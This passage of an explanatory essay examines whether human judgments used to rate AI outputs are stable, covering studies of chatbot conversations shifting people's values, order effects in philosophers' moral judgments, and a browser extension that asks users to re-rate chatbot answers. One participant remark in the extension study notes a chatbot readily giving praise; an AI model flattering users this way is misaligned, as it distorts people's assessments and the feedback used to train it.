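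150 participants discussed only the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice on it. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to these four groups.

The main measure was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social values, such as tradition and care for others. These are the changes from the first questionnaire, compared with the change in the group that read the text. Individual items used a scale from 1 to 6:

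| Model | After the conversation | After the next dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | No significant difference |
| Claude | +0.38 | No significant difference |
| Gemini | +0.31 | No significant difference |

The first set of shifts ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium. The last stage of the study took about six minutes, and by its end the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08. Personal values concerned with success and status rose most.

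The gap between the chatbot groups and the comparison group closed partly because chatbot users returned to their earlier values and partly because people who had never talked to a chatbot also moved toward personal values. Between the second and third questionnaires, scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the comparison group's score rose by 0.11.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of conversation from the effects of spending more time and putting thoughts into words. People in the chatbot groups had to send at least five messages or wait until ten minutes had passed, and they spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on this stage than the comparison group. Asking another group to write about the dilemma for the same amount of time, without a chatbot, would help separate these explanations.

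The conditions also differed in content, since the fixed text only restated points already in the dilemma, while a chatbot could raise new ones. The shift may therefore have come from new arguments, even though the models had instructions not to take sides.

We also don't know whether the shift affected anyone's decisions, because Rahman, Sadek and Desai did not record which option people recommended. The advice reused words and ideas from each person's conversation, but advice from different people did not become more alike.

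Raters who label preferences just after talking to an AI may judge an output by priorities they will not hold a few minutes later. All three models moved people in almost the same direction, so comparing one assistant with another would not reveal the problem.

A lasting change in judgment isn't necessarily an improvement, because deliberate persuasion can also produce one. Rahman, Sadek and Desai describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which the researchers instructed a chatbot to shift people's moral judgments. Five-minute conversations with the chatbot changed those judgments for two weeks.

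### Philosophers and the order of cases

More practice in moral reasoning might help raters resist such influences. Professional philosophers are a good group to test this on, because they spend years comparing difficult cases and looking for principles that explain them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral scenarios in different orders. Some scenarios concerned whether causing harm by acting is worse than allowing it, and others whether people deserve more blame when the same behaviour happens to turn out badly. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'.

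The order of the cases also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. Two philosophers who began with the same views could therefore adopt different principles because they saw the cases in different orders, and then carefully apply those principles to new cases.

Some philosophers reply that only judgments made after careful reflection should count. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) examine this argument, known as the reflection defense, in *On second thought*. The defense works only if reflection protects people from irrelevant influences such as the order or wording of the cases.

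Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether reflection reduces bias in philosophers' judgments. They used the trolley problem, which asks when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley, and a disease scenario in which the same outcomes were described in different ways. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it.

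The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers were no less affected than other academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the order effects remain after accounting for people's familiarity with the cases and self-reported expertise, and later studies have confirmed them.

These results concern dilemmas with strong considerations on both sides, so they don't show that order would change a philosopher's view of an obviously cruel act. Participants also reflected alone, without hearing objections or learning what the consequences would be. Either of these might lead a rater to correct a judgment that a pause alone would not change.

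### Does reflection reveal a view or create one?

One interpretation is that reflection reveals what people already care about. A rater may call a reply harmful because of one alarming word, then realise that the reply is a safety warning. The second judgment fits the rater's values better, and the rater would probably agree that the first was a mistake. If reflection usually works like this, people should reach the same view whichever considerations they examine first.

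Supporters of this interpretation can also question whether the experiments tested the right kind of reflection. According to a summary in Daily Nous, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius distinguishes analysing the reasons for a choice from fitting one's values and needs into a coherent whole. She argues that the second matters more for good decisions, and that much of the evidence against reflection concerns only the first. A short delay before a trolley problem is unlikely to prompt the second kind.

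The other interpretation is that reflection creates the view. People build an answer from the considerations that come to mind, which depend on the wording, the order and the people around them. The effect of order on philosophers' principles supports this interpretation, because those principles are products of reflection.

Making up an answer on the spot doesn't necessarily mean that the answer will vary, however. Suppose a rater knows ten equally important considerations about whether an output is harmful, six for and four against. The rater follows the majority of those that come to mind:

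| Considerations recalled | Chance of the label "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 9 | 100% |

This rater constructs the label every time. If the rater bases each label on a single random consideration, two labels will differ 48% of the time, but with enough thought the rater will always choose the same label.

Now suppose that thinking of a consideration makes it more likely to come to mind again. We can model this with ten cards, one for each consideration. The rater draws a card at random, returns it with a copy, and repeats this many times. Each draw changes the balance less than the one before, so the rater's view settles down, but it settles in favour of "harmful" only about 75% of the time. If the same rater could start over, the two final views would be on opposite sides about 38% of the time.

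Both raters would become more settled as they thought longer, and both could give the same answer if asked again next month. The most useful of the five signs of convergence here is therefore whether the order and source of help affect a rater's final view. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning similar people to different orders, arguments or mediators and comparing their final views, since they can't make one person start again with a clear mind.

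### Asking users again after they have acted

A developer could ask users to judge an answer again after they have had time to use it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* and built a browser extension, BITE, to do it. After a user talks with a chatbot about a topic such as travel or shopping, BITE asks them to rate the answer on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness.

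The extension then watches for a related email, such as a booking confirmation. If the email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the original answer and asks the user to rate it again. The user can also share their browsing history from between the two ratings.

In a two-week trial, eight people used the extension. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart:

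| Quality | Rating rose | Rating fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most changes made the assessment less favourable, including the increases in perceived harm. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correction for five comparisons. The p-values suggest that the changes came from very few people. If the tests had counted all 71 pairs separately, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would have produced a p-value far below 0.068. The tests probably used one average per person, with only three or four people changing their ratings for clarity or harmfulness.

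The direction of the changes doesn't prove that the later ratings were better. People who start near the top of a five-point scale have more room to move down than up. The repeated surveys may also have made participants more critical. One participant said the surveys drew attention to how readily the chatbot gave praise.

Interviews suggest that new facts caused some of the changes. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that the chatbot described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. This participant corrected a factual belief, as did customers in the shopping experiment who learned that a product lacked the feature they wanted. Such corrections don't show that people would also settle on better judgments about fairness or offensiveness.

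The trial also had no comparison group. A related email doesn't prove that the user had acted on the chatbot's advice, and some ratings would have changed after 44 hours anyway. Gebreegziabher and colleagues could measure how much ratings change over time by asking for a second rating of randomly chosen conversations after the same delay, whether or not a related email had arrived.
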